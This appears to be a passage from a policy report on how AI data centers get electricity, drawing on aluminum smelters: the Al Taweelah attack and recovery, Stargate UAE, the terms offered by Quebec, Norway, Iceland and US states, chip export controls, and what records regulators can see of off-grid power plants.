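| March 28 | 0 | 0% |
| May 26 | 1 | Under 1% |
| August 10 | 227 | 18% |
| August 26 | 315 | 25% |
| December 1 | About 950 | 75% |

Sinha's *EGA restarts quarter of Al Taweelah smelter after Iran attack* gives the August 26 figure and reports that about 1,000 people were working on the recovery. The last row assumes that the 75% in Jain (2026), *EGA restarts first Al Taweelah potline as smelter restoration reaches 75%*, refers to cells. Crews restarted about three cells a day until early August. The pace then roughly doubled, helped by work on all three potlines at once. The last of the three had resumed on August 3, according to Mining Technology. At the autumn's rate of six or seven cells a day, the remaining cells would be back by late January, which fits EGA's target of full output in the first quarter of 2027.

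On that schedule the smelter will have lost about 200 days of full production, or about 860,000 tonnes of aluminum. At December's London price it would have sold for about $2.4 billion, six times the cost of the repairs, though EGA also saved the alumina and fuel it would have used. The alumina refinery on the same site, which has no cells to freeze, reached half its normal output within days of restarting in July. It was back at full production by early December (Jain, 2026, *EGA's Al Taweelah alumina refinery ramps-up to full production*).

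EGA earned $1.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization in the first half of 2026, up from a year earlier even after the cost of the attack, because aluminum prices had jumped and Jebel Ali never stopped running. Having a second smelter with its own power station in another emirate helped protect EGA's earnings. Blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz was a separate problem that affected both sites.

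### What the grid link could have carried

At the time of the attack, Al Taweelah's grid connection had a capacity of 640 megavolt-amperes (MVA). An MVA rating describes how much current the lines and transformers can carry, and the usable power is usually slightly lower. At a typical ratio of 0.95 MW per MVA, the connection could deliver about 610 MW.

The site uses 23 TWh a year, an average load of about 2,630 MW, so the grid could replace only 23% of it. One of the three potlines uses about 850 MW on average. The whole link could therefore have given that potline a little over 70% of its normal power, perhaps enough to keep its cells liquid while the other two lines froze.

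EGA was well protected against ordinary breakdowns, such as losing a turbine or two, but not against losing the whole station. The station had about 470 MW more capacity than the average load, and the link added 610 MW, so the site could lose more than 1,000 MW of its generators and keep running.

TAQA's transmission business is enlarging the link to 3,360 MVA and is due to finish in 2027. The link would then deliver about 3,190 MW, a fifth more than the average load, so the smelter could run without its neighboring station. The larger link might not have saved the cells on March 28, because the lines and substations would have had to survive the attack. EGA also evacuated the site, and a potline can't run for long without people to tend it.

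### Stargate UAE

The largest AI project in the Gulf is a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 5 GW, nearly twice the average load at Al Taweelah. Its first gigawatt, announced as Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI. According to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025), the builder is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother. The American partners include Oracle and Nvidia, according to The New Arab. G42 is also the likely owner of the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, in which case OpenAI would own neither the building nor the machines.

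State companies will probably supply the electricity as well. When the American and UAE governments announced the campus, they said it would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. TAQA says its investment program of about $10 billion is intended to meet rising demand and support AI in Abu Dhabi, according to Zawya's *TAQA reports net income*. The program includes a gigawatt of round-the-clock power from solar panels and batteries, a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra and new grid lines. Abu Dhabi's AI campus may therefore skip private generation, which the emirate's smelter is only now giving up.

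The host bears most of the sunk investment here. Epoch AI projects a capital cost of $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt, and if OpenAI left, G42 would have to find another customer for it. Winston Ma of New York University says in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, that without long commitments from Western companies such projects risk becoming "high-tech real estate with empty servers". OpenAI may therefore gain leverage once the site is built, unlike Vernon's foreign investor, which lost it. The American government also has leverage through its export licenses for chips, and Abu Dhabi has some as well because Gulf state funds are significant investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

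The start date has slipped by a quarter, which is a short delay during a war. Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, reported that work on the first 200 MW was on schedule. By September 2026 the developer, G42's affiliate Khazna, was promising the fourth quarter. On November 18 Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction and projected 200 MW for December and the full gigawatt for about January 2028, though its latest satellite image was a year old. The first phase reportedly no longer uses the Stargate name, and OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, which may matter more than the delay. OpenAI says it is making good progress in the UAE.

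### Attacks on data centers

Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain on March 1, four weeks before the attack on the smelters. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that the strikes disrupted banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf for more than a day. In July, Iran said it had hit two more Amazon sites in Bahrain with missiles, and satellite images showed damage to both. A spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy". In September, Amazon was still advising customers to avoid parts of its network in the region.

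On April 3, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a Revolutionary Guards general, released a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE and said Iran would strike the campus if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. The campus's safety then depended on a decision in Washington that neither OpenAI nor G42 controlled.

Amazon's customers could move some of their work to other regions, but a direct hit causes a larger financial loss at a data center than at a smelter. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will cost about $38 million per megawatt, while a smelter costs about $5 million per megawatt. Nearly all of the difference is the cost of chips, which a fire would destroy.

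Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels and so has an interest, estimates that walls and server protection add 5% to 7% to a data center's cost. If that applied to the whole cost of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI puts at $7.6 billion, protection would add $380 million to $530 million. Panels around the servers would not protect turbines, transformers or cooling equipment that stand in the open.

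Investors have not pulled out. Khazna says customer demand has not slowed, and Saudi Arabia's state-backed Humain still plans more than 6 GW. Amazon has promised only up to 50 MW there by 2028, and an adviser to data center operators told Fattah and colleagues that foreign investors were divided over whether to go ahead or wait.

### Whether a plant on site makes a data center safer

Al Taweelah looks like a strong argument against putting a power station next to its customer, because one attack stopped both. A grid draws on stations spread over a wide area and can usually lose one without cutting anyone off.

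But grids also fail, often for reasons unrelated to war. The blackout across Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, interrupted Alcoa's restart of its San Ciprián smelter in northwestern Spain, which did not resume until July. In December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and cut power to about 45,000 customers, some for days. A data center with its own power plant would have kept running through either event. If Iran had waged a campaign against the UAE's public power stations, a site with its own plant might have been better off than its neighbors.

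Each side is partly right, because backup power protects well against unrelated failures but poorly against a single event that disables every source. Suppose a site's own plant and its grid connection each have a 2% chance of a long failure in a given year, and either could carry the whole load. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.04%. Adding a 1% chance of an attack that disables the plant and the substation together raises the total to about 1%, roughly 25 times as high. A third or fourth source of power connected through the same substation would hardly reduce it. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for any site.

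A loss of gas supply can be such an event. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, the cold disabled gas wells and pipelines as well as power plants, so a data center with its own turbines could have lost fuel when the grid went down. A single event could also hit both sources if the grid's plants are close to the company's own. Abu Dhabi has awarded a new 2.6 GW station, Taweelah C, to a group led by TAQA, according to OGN's *Taqa reports 9.7pc rise in first-half 2026 net income*. Judging by its name, the station is in the same district as EGA's 3.1 GW, so buying from the grid may spread EGA's risk less than it seems.

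On balance, an on-site plant with a substantial grid link makes sense where the main dangers are storms, equipment faults and grid-connection queues, as in most of the United States. Where someone may attack the site, the distance between power sources matters more than their number. A second power line that takes another route to a substation well away from the turbines is probably worth more than extra generators in the same yard, though it costs more and takes longer to permit. The operator can also keep copies of its models and customers' data in another region, which no smelter can do with its cells.

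Selling a power plant to a utility changes who pays for damage from an attack, but the plant stays in the same place. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes acts of war. Had the Al Taweelah sale closed before March 28, TAQA and Dubal Holding would have owned a damaged station with a contract to supply EWEC, and EWEC would have had to find power for a smelter that could not use it. The contract for any large plant should therefore state who pays for repairs after an attack, and whether the customer must keep paying while the plant or the data center is out of action.

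## Compare the places that compete for the project

A company that fears attacks in the Gulf can build somewhere else. Companies also leave, or say they will, over prices, taxes and slow permits. Jurisdiction shopping means choosing a location for its lighter rules or better terms, or threatening to do so. Smelter owners have done this for a century, and governments can learn from their record which threats to take seriously.

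### Where the smelters went

Japan lost nearly all its smelters within about ten years. In 1978 those smelters could make 1.64 million tonnes of aluminum a year, more than American smelters can make today. Japan relied on thermal power plants for about 70% of its energy, and the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 made electricity too expensive for smelting, according to Nippon Light Metal's *Discontinuation of Electrolytic Aluminum Smelting Business* (2014). The government classed smelting as a structurally depressed industry, and the companies cut capacity on the advice of an official council. Nippon Light Metal closed its Niigata smelter in 1980 and its Tomakomai smelter in 1985.

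The company's third smelter, Kambara, ran on hydroelectric power and stayed open until 2014. By then its capacity had fallen from 113,000 tonnes to 7,000, and its 21 workers made unusually pure metal for electronics. The company closed it because the furnaces were worn out and replacing them would have cost too much. Cheap electricity kept Kambara open for almost 30 years after Tomakomai closed but did not justify rebuilding the plant.

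Japanese companies invested in new smelters abroad and imported the metal, and rarely moved their old plants. A Japanese consortium opened a smelter at Asahan in Indonesia in 1982, with its own two hydroelectric stations. Indonesia took it over in 2013, when the 30-year agreement ended. Other Japanese investors bought into the Boyne smelter in Australia and joined the group that planned Alouette in Quebec, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Nonferrous Metals* (1990).

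The American decline took much longer. Capacity fell from 4.8 million tonnes in 1980 to 4.0 million in 1988 as ten smelters closed, all in the South. The Aluminum Association counts another 1.3 million tonnes closed between 2000 and 2003 and 1.4 million between 2005 and 2015. Merrill's *Aluminum* (2026), a US Geological Survey summary, lists American capacity at 1.31 million tonnes in 2025. That figure still includes the Hawesville smelter, which Century has since sold.

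American companies were expanding in Canada while they closed plants at home. In the late 1980s Reynolds was enlarging its Baie-Comeau smelter in Quebec from 280,000 to 400,000 tonnes. Alumax, another American producer, sold stakes in three of its American smelters and used the money to buy a quarter of the Bécancour smelter. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aluminum Manufacturing* says that lower power costs attract smelters to Canada and Iceland, and that the newest American smelter opened in 1980.

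The table uses Merrill's figures for 2025. The last column assumes 14 MWh per tonne.

| | Capacity, million tonnes | Production, million tonnes | Average power needed for that production |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.31 | 0.66 | 1.1 GW |
| Canada | 3.31 | 3.30 | 5.3 GW |
| Norway | 1.46 | 1.30 | 2.1 GW |
| Iceland | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.2 GW |
| United Arab Emirates | 2.79 | 2.70 | 4.3 GW |
| Bahrain | 1.62 | 1.60 | 2.6 GW |

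The smelters outside the United States in this table use about 15 GW, half the capacity of the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. Even if all of these smelters closed, the electricity they freed would cover only a small part of what AI companies plan to use, so these places can attract individual projects but cannot replace the United States as a home for the industry.

### When an existing plant leaves

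Owners usually closed a smelter when a power contract ended or the plant needed expensive work, often after years of partial operation. Alcoa stopped production at its smelter in Wenatchee, Washington, in 2015, although it had a contract for 26% of the output of two public hydroelectric projects. In 2018 it paid the local utility $62.4 million under that contract and permanently closed one of the potlines, according to Bell's article *From smelters to servers* in the trade publication Aluminum Market Update.

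Owning dams did not keep Alcoa's Tennessee smelter open either. Its four dams had 366 MW of capacity, but making its full 291,000 tonnes a year would have taken about 465 MW around the clock. The smelter also bought power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, at a much higher cost. Both potlines had stopped by 2010, and Alcoa sold the dams in 2012.

When a company threatens to close an existing smelter and leave, officials should ask when its power contract ends and when its next large repair is due. For a data center, they should ask when the next purchase of chips is due. In both industries, a threat to put a new project elsewhere is much more believable, because the company has not yet spent the money.

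Closed smelter sites are now valuable to data centers. Alcoa hopes to raise $500 million to $1 billion over five years from ten of its closed sites. Ritenbaugh's *Smelter news, earnings and tariffs, of course* reports that Alcoa's chief executive, Bill Oplinger, said the company had planned to sell them anyway, but that AI changed their value. Alcoa sold a former smelter site at Rockdale, Texas, for $240 million in 2021, and the chip company AMD later leased data center space there. In April 2026 Alcoa was close to selling its closed plant at Massena, New York, to the bitcoin company NYDIG, according to Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026).

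New York State also chose to keep Alcoa's other Massena smelter. The state's power authority agreed to supply it with 240 MW for ten years from April 2026, with two possible five-year extensions, according to BIC Magazine's *Alcoa Corporation secures long-term energy contract*. A public power authority with cheap hydroelectricity can choose to keep a smelter, while a private generator would probably sell to whoever paid most.

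### What four places offer data centers now

| | Iceland | Quebec | Norway | Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available power | Little, unless someone builds a new station or a smelter closes | About 800 MW of growth expected by 2035 | About 3.2 GW reserved for data centers and 4.3 GW in the queue | 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi; more than 6 GW planned by Humain in Saudi Arabia |
| Who allocates it | Landsvirkjun and smaller power companies | Provincial government, for projects above 5 MW | Grid companies; the government can give priority for national security | State companies |
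| Price | Negotiated, usually confidential | Proposed average of C$130 per MWh | Market price, low in the north | No public figure |
| Conditions | Possible supply cuts in dry years | Selection by the province; a special rate | Registration and security rules, but no license for the data center | State-linked partner and American chip licenses |
| Opposition | Mainly to new dams and power lines | Industry opposes the rate | Several parties want a licensing system | Little open opposition; Iranian attacks |

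#### Quebec

In February 2026, Quebec's public utility, Hydro-Québec, proposed charging data centers that need more than 5 MW an average of 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, about double what large customers pay now. Existing data centers would have five years to move to the new rate. Crypto miners would pay 19.5 cents. According to Hydro-Québec's *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* (2026), data centers in the province use about 200 MW at peak, and that could reach 1,000 MW by 2035.

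The province's energy regulator has not yet approved the rates, and in October the Quebec Superior Court struck down two government decrees that supported them. Justice Élif Oral ruled that the government may tell the regulator its concerns but may not dictate the outcome, according to The Canadian Press' *Hydro-Québec maintains plan to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026). She also rejected the companies' claim that the government had acted in bad faith. Hearings were due to continue in December, under a newly elected Parti Québécois government. Jocelyn Allard, who speaks for Quebec's large industrial electricity users, welcomed the ruling and said the province can already refuse any project above 5 MW or sign a special contract with it.

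The new rate is unlikely to drive away AI companies. An extra C$65 per MWh would cost a 100 MW site running all year about C$57 million, less than 4% of what Microsoft pays Nebius for that much capacity. La Presse Canadienne's *La hausse des tarifs d'électricité* (2026), published during the October hearings, also concludes that the increase should not deter data centers. Ordinary cloud services and crypto mining earn less per megawatt, so the rate could matter more to them.

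Google, which announced a C$735 million data center in the province in 2021, wants the regulator to reject the proposal. In evidence filed in July, Google (2026) objects to charging data centers the full cost of new power plants. The objection has some merit for data centers that are already connected, because the system already serves them, but it is weaker for new ones. In Crampes and Estache's model, other customers are protected only if the newcomer pays for the capacity it requires.

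The province made a different choice for Alouette, the largest smelter in North America. In 2025 the smelter extended its contract with Hydro-Québec from 2029 to 2045 and promised US$1.1 billion of upgrades, according to Bell in *Aluminerie Alouette's Power Move*. The current contract covers 965 MW, almost five times the peak demand of all Quebec's data centers. Under the new contract, the price of power will rise with the price of aluminum, with protection for the smelter when aluminum prices are low.

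Alouette's electricity cost about $599 per tonne in 2024, or about $43 per MWh at 14 MWh per tonne. The proposed data center rate is roughly US$95 per MWh. If Hydro-Québec could sell all of Alouette's 965 MW at that rate, it would earn about $440 million more a year. Alouette employs roughly 900 people, so the difference is nearly half a million dollars per job each year.

That overstates the sacrifice, because Hydro-Québec expects data centers to add only about 800 MW across the province by 2035, and some of them would not want to be in Sept-Îles, a remote port on the St. Lawrence. The smelter also supports suppliers and a town. But by committing the power until 2045, the province gave up the chance to reconsider if AI companies' demand grew faster than Hydro-Québec expected.

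#### Norway

Norway has required concessions for large waterfalls since the early twentieth century, but it has no licensing system for data centers. The waterfall laws do not apply to a data center that buys power from the grid, because it acquires no waterfall. On March 12, 2026, the Storting, Norway's parliament, considered a Socialist Left Party proposal for a national licensing system for data centers. It did not adopt the proposal, but it asked the government to review the industry's effects on society and to propose a ban on new crypto-mining centers, according to Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament* (2026).

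The vote cut across the usual left-right division. The Conservatives supported licensing with the Socialist Left, Centre, Red and Green parties, while the governing Labour Party opposed it with the Progress and Liberal parties, according to BAHR's *Norway and Data centres*. The digitalization minister argued that another approval would slow projects without shortening the grid queue. She was right that a license creates no electricity, but it could let the government choose among projects when there isn't enough power for all of them.

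Grid capacity is short, but the size of the queue exaggerates the shortage. The Norwegian government's *A data centre industry for a greener future* reports 2,691 MW reserved for new data centers. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Data centres in Norway* gives 3.2 GW, probably from a later count, and says this is 40% of all reserved capacity. Data centers drawing 3.2 GW all year would use 28 TWh. The Board cites a forecast of about 9 TWh by 2030, and the government's energy regulator expects only 6. Developers have probably reserved far more than they will use, as they did in Ohio before AEP required minimum payments.

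Since July 1, 2026, the Norwegian government has been able to require grid companies to move some customers ahead in the connection queue in the interests of national security. CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026) describes this power, and Sands' *Prioritisation of Grid Connections in Light of National Security Considerations* (2026) notes that the government presented it as a tool for exceptional cases. It could help a defense contractor, or perhaps a data center that the state relies on.

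Denmark and Britain have gone further than Norway, in opposite directions. Denmark passed an emergency law in August that ranks data centers behind other customers, taking into account how far each is willing to vary its demand, while Britain gives data centers priority, according to Bloomberg's *Denmark Publishes Emergency Grid Law That Puts Data Centers Last* (2026). A developer refused in Denmark could try Britain, but electricity there is expensive and the grid queue is long.

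#### Narvik, where the tenant left and the project stayed

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025. The site at Narvik, in the far north, was to have 230 MW of capacity at first and 520 MW later. It was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* attributed the choice of site to the area's cheap hydropower, cool climate and industrial base. Nscale, a British AI cloud company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial investor, were each to own half of the site.

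OpenAI never signed for capacity at Stargate Norway. It had wanted about half of the site's 230 MW, according to Quartz (2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent 30,000 more chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. Microsoft's rental is due to begin in 2027, which puts the site behind the schedule OpenAI first announced, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*.

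OpenAI also paused its Stargate project in Britain, blaming energy costs and uncertain regulation, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Secures Former OpenAI "Stargate" Site in Norway for AI Infrastructure*. High power prices could matter there, since in Epoch AI's model electricity would be about 18% of a site's yearly cost at $250 per MWh, compared with 7% at the American price. But OpenAI gave up its plans in Narvik too, where power is cheap, so electricity prices alone probably don't explain the cutbacks.

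Norway lost little when OpenAI left, because another company wanted the same connection. New Zealand had no replacement when Rio Tinto threatened to close Tiwai Point. Before offering a concession to keep a company at a connected site, a government should find out who else would take the site. If AI companies stop expanding, replacements will be harder to find, and a company's threat to leave will be more serious.

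#### Iceland and the Gulf

Iceland's data centers use about 5% of the country's electricity, a small fraction of what its smelters use. Many of the data centers grew by mining bitcoin. In December 2021, when its reservoirs were low, Landsvirkjun cut deliveries to smelters and data centers and turned away new crypto miners. An AI company would face a similar risk if it accepted power that Landsvirkjun can interrupt.

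A large AI site would need either new power stations, which environmental groups often oppose, or power that a smelter now uses. Rio Tinto's Straumsvík contract covers an average of about 335 MW for existing production and runs until 2036. If data center companies are willing to bid for that power in the 2030s, Landsvirkjun will have a stronger negotiating position than it did in 2020, even if it prefers to keep the smelter.

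Iceland also poses a technical difficulty, because its grid has no connection to another country and carries about 2,300 MW on average. If a 335 MW training site halved its use within seconds, national demand would fall by about 7%. The site would need batteries or a limit on how fast its demand could change, unlike a smelter, whose load is steady.

Gulf hosts offer generous terms, as Stargate UAE shows, but a company that builds there accepts a risk of war and depends on permission from two governments.

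### Competition among American states

AI companies also compare American states. Five states had 83% of the planned behind-the-meter capacity in Thomas's June survey, with Texas far ahead. He attributes this to gas production and to rules that favor quick development. A developer that needs a large gas plant wants to be near a gas field or a major pipeline, which narrows its choice of states before it considers their rules.

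Ohio competes by deciding quickly. House Bill 15, a 2025 law, created a 45-day approval for behind-the-meter plants, with no public notice, hearing or required consultation with local officials. The law weakens AEP Ohio's large-load tariff, because a company that dislikes the minimum payments can apply to build its own plant and get a quick decision. A developer may still have to apply more than once, as Vantage did for a 1.3 GW plant at Millersport.

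New Mexico offers tax relief through industrial revenue bonds. In this kind of deal, the county holds legal title to the property while the company finances and uses it, which exempts the property from ordinary property tax. The $165 billion in bonds for Project Jupiter exceeds the state's yearly economic output, but Doña Ana County is not lending that money. In place of the tax, the developers promised the county about $360 million over 30 years. That is $12 million a year, or about $4,900 per megawatt of planned generation. The cooperatives at Hawesville will collect about $33,000 per megawatt, on top of the cost of power.

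The state's 2025 microgrid law, House Bill 93, gave the project a second concession by exempting it from the renewable energy rules that utilities must follow. Neither concession secured the pipeline crossing, so favorable terms from a county and a legislature are not enough.

Wyoming has no income tax on companies or individuals, and its governor, Mark Gordon, favors innovation over regulation, as Thomas reports. Large industrial projects there normally face an 18-month review, but some developers avoid it by building in existing industrial parks. Crusoe plans to start its Project Jade, which has approval for up to 10 GW, with 900 MW of fuel cells. If the fuel cells run on Wyoming gas at $3 per MMBtu, the state's 6% tax on gas production would bring in about $10 million a year. Some of that gas would have been sold to other customers anyway, so the state's net gain would be smaller.

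Texas has abundant gas and a large construction industry, but its most valuable offer may be an exemption from sales tax. Anthropic's equipment at Hawesville will cost about $25 million per megawatt. At Texas's state rate of 6.25%, the tax on that much equipment would be about $1.6 million per megawatt, more than the cost of two and a half years of electricity in Epoch AI's model. The exemption would save the company nearly as much again each time it replaced its chips. By 2025 state officials estimated the exemption was costing Texas about $1 billion a year.

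In return, states usually get construction work, some permanent jobs, and whatever tax they have not waived. A gas plant also brings local pollution, and the money may not go to the people who live beside it. West Virginia's 2025 law on data centers and microgrids overrides local zoning and leaves counties only 30% of the property tax from qualifying data centers. *Contested 5-GW Ridgeline Gas, Solar, and Data-Center Complex in West Virginia* (Patel, 2026) reports that opponents challenged Ridgeline, a 5 GW gas, solar and data center project in the state, but that state regulators resolved a dispute over control of the site in August.

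Supporters of these offers argue that a state that asks for more will lose the project. That is plausible where two states have equally good gas supplies and equally quick permits, because tax on the chips is then the largest remaining difference. It is much less plausible where one state can get a site running a year earlier, because that year would be worth about $10 million per megawatt in revenue, more than six times the Texas sales tax. A state with a real advantage in speed can therefore keep its taxes and still win the project. Other states may find that their tax relief mostly goes to companies that had no better place to build.

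### What ties an AI lab to Washington

An AI lab is under the same federal law in Texas as in Ohio, and much of that law still applies to an American lab that builds in Norway or Abu Dhabi. Export controls on chips are the clearest example. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the Commerce Department began restricting exports of the most advanced ones to China in October 2022. A year later it extended license requirements to many other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

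The department's rules can quickly change a country's appeal. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have let companies ship chips freely to 18 allies, including Canada and Norway, while limiting how many most other countries could buy. The limits applied to Iceland even though it belongs to NATO. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. At about 2 kilowatts per processor, including cooling, each company's chips would draw around 70 MW, roughly a third of the first phase at Stargate UAE. Abu Dhabi could build several gigawatts of power plants and still have too few chips to use the electricity.

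The Commerce Department can also restrict the release of AI models. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 after a government request. An October analysis on the legal website Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the administration described its framework as voluntary.

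A private power plant would not have affected the order, which concerned what Anthropic could offer its customers. Owning one would have made the 19 days more expensive if Anthropic had no other use for the computing. At the full rate, Anthropic's deal with SpaceX costs about $790 million for 19 days, and Anthropic could not have canceled it that quickly. A company with long contracts for power and buildings would also have to keep paying during an order. It would lose only part of the value of its chips, because it could still use them for research or older models.

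Owning generation protects a lab against some weaker forms of pressure. If the lab did not use the grid, a governor or state regulator who wanted concessions could not delay its connection or raise its electricity rate. The lab would still need gas, an air permit and a local workforce, and the federal government could put pressure on it through chip exports, security rules or its own contracts.

Moving abroad would not free the lab from much government control. In many countries it would need licenses for its chips, and American export law can also cover its technology and the work of its American staff. The host government would gain power over the site too. Threatening to leave might still win the lab faster permits, because Washington wants AI companies to build at home, but the lab probably couldn't move quickly.

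Having its own electricity gives a company little protection against a government that controls its access to customers and banks, as the Russian aluminum producer Rusal shows. Rusal's parent company, En+, owns Siberian dams that supply most of Rusal's smelters. In April 2018 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Rusal, En+ and their main shareholder, Oleg Deripaska. The dams kept running, but traders and banks stopped dealing with Rusal, and its shares lost about half their value in a day.

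Aluminum prices had jumped and European factories needed Rusal's metal and alumina, so the Treasury repeatedly extended the deadline for customers to stop buying. It lifted the sanctions on the companies in January 2019, after Deripaska agreed to reduce his holding in En+ to below half. Customers' need for its products gave Rusal some bargaining power that its dams could not. An AI lab would get similar protection from businesses and government agencies that could not easily do without its models.

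## Map what authorities can still see

To enforce chip licenses, permits and laws on AI models, officials need to know that a site exists, how big it is and who uses it. A utility that connects a site learns these things early. An off-grid site still leaves records, but other offices hold them, and some exist only if the company applies for a permit.

### Records with and without a grid connection

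A developer that wants grid power for a large site files a connection request, often years before construction, giving the location, the expected load and the date it needs power. The utility studies the request and may need its regulator's approval for new lines, new plants or a special contract. Once the site opens, the utility meters its electricity use hourly. The public sees much less, because utilities keep each customer's consumption confidential and developers often file through subsidiaries whose names don't identify the parent company.

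An on-site gas plant normally needs an air permit and a pipeline. American pipelines that cross state lines must post online each day how much gas they are scheduled to deliver at each point. A gigawatt of simple-cycle gas turbines at full output burns about 240,000 MMBtu a day, enough to stand out in those postings. Many pipelines in Texas stay inside the state, so they don't have to post, and in 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that would have required the largest of them to do so.

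| Record | Site on the grid | Off-grid site with a gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Yes, often years ahead | Disappears |
| Rate case or special contract | Yes, if the utility builds for the site | Disappears |
| Hourly metered load | Held by the utility | Disappears; only the operator has it |
| Federal power plant survey | Covers on-site generators | Disappears |
| Air permit | Usually for backup generators only | Appears, for the whole plant |
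| Pipeline application and gas deliveries | Rare | Appears |
| Turbine deliveries | Rare | Appears, on public roads |
| Heat and exhaust | Heat from cooling equipment | Hot turbine stacks and nitrogen oxides as well |
| Buildings, land purchases, construction jobs | Yes | Yes |

When a site leaves the grid, records of how much electricity it uses disappear, and the new ones mostly describe how much its plant could produce. Capacity is a weaker guide because developers install spare machines. A behind-the-meter plant that keeps a grid connection produces both kinds of record, so it is the easiest to follow. Visibility also depends on local rules. Ohio's fast approvals need no public notice, so neighbors there may first hear of a plant when the equipment arrives.

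### What federal surveys and European rules require

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy, collects the main federal data on power plants. It uses Form 860 to record each plant's owner, location and generators, including planned ones, and Form 923 to record output and fuel use. Both are mandatory for plants of at least 1 MW, but the instructions have long exempted plants that have no grid connection through which they can draw or deliver power. A 2,000 MW plant with no connection would therefore not have to report, even though a factory with a 1 MW generator and an ordinary utility account would. Removing the connection requirement would close most of this gap. The EIA has to renew its forms every three years, so an official should check the current wording.

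The EIA has had trouble surveying the customers directly. Early in 2024 it began an emergency survey of electricity use by bitcoin miners. Miners sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. In 2026 it began pilot surveys of data centers in a few regions.

A separate Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) program requires any site that emits more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to report its emissions, whether or not it has a grid connection. A 10 MW gas plant running all year would emit more than that. In 2025, however, the EPA proposed ending this requirement for most industries.

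The European Union puts the reporting duty on the data center instead of the power plant. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, except those that serve only defense or civil protection. Owners and operators must report figures such as installed power, total energy use and water use every year, whatever the source of their electricity. A European database publishes national totals but keeps the figures for single sites confidential, so regulators can see more than the public can.

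Annual reports also arrive late. The operator of a data center that opened in January 2027 would report its first full year in May 2028, but xAI took about four months to go from groundwork to power at its first Memphis site. A government that wants earlier notice has to ask for it before construction.

### China's captive coal plants

The Weiqiao group began with cotton mills in Zouping, in Shandong province, eastern China. It built its first coal-fired power plant around 1999, moved into aluminum soon afterward, and kept adding smelters and power plants together. It ran its own power lines, separate from those of the State Grid, the company that supplies most of China. In 2012 Chinese newspapers reported that Weiqiao was selling power to nearby households and businesses for about a third less than the State Grid charged.

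By 2016 Weiqiao's aluminum company, China Hongqiao, was the world's largest producer and made about 6 million tonnes a year. Smelting that much takes nearly 10 GW of continuous power, more than twice what the smelters of the United Arab Emirates use. Across China, coal plants owned by factories had passed 100 GW of operating capacity, close to what developers have announced for American data centers.

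Part of Weiqiao's advantage was real, because its plants stood beside its smelters and needed no long transmission lines. Another part came from avoiding charges. Chinese electricity bills include levies for renewable energy, dams and other public purposes, and industrial customers also pay extra to keep household bills low. Grid companies collect these charges through the bill, so a company that generates its own electricity isn't billed for them, and many such companies left the levies unpaid. At the 2016 rate of 0.019 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the renewable energy levy alone would have cost Hongqiao about 1.6 billion yuan ($240 million) a year.

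Weiqiao's admirers in China saw it as a private company that had beaten a state monopoly, and asked why it should pay toward a grid it didn't use. That is a reasonable objection to grid charges, but a weaker one to levies that fund renewable energy, since everyone benefits from cleaner air.

In November 2015 Beijing issued guidance on captive coal plants as part of a wider electricity reform. It required new plants to fit state plans, and owners to meet emission standards, help balance the grid, and pay the levies, the household subsidy and a charge for backup. The toughest enforcement came through the smelters. In April 2017 four ministries began a campaign against aluminum capacity that companies had built without approval, and that summer Shandong ordered Weiqiao to close 2.68 million tonnes of it, about twice total US capacity today. In 2018 the province set the household subsidy for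 captive plants at about 0.10 yuan per kilowatt-hour, with half that rate during a transition. Even the half rate added about 700 yuan, or $100, to the cost of a tonne of aluminum. Weiqiao later began moving about 2 million tonnes of capacity to Yunnan, which has plentiful hydropower.

The power plants were too large to overlook. The county and the province knew about them but had little reason to complain to Beijing about an employer that also sold cheap electricity. Investors couldn't check the cost of the electricity Hongqiao generated against utility bills, as they could for a smelter that buys its power. In 2017 a short seller, Emerson Analytics, accused Hongqiao of understating that cost to inflate its profits. Hongqiao denied it, but trading in its shares stopped for about seven months.

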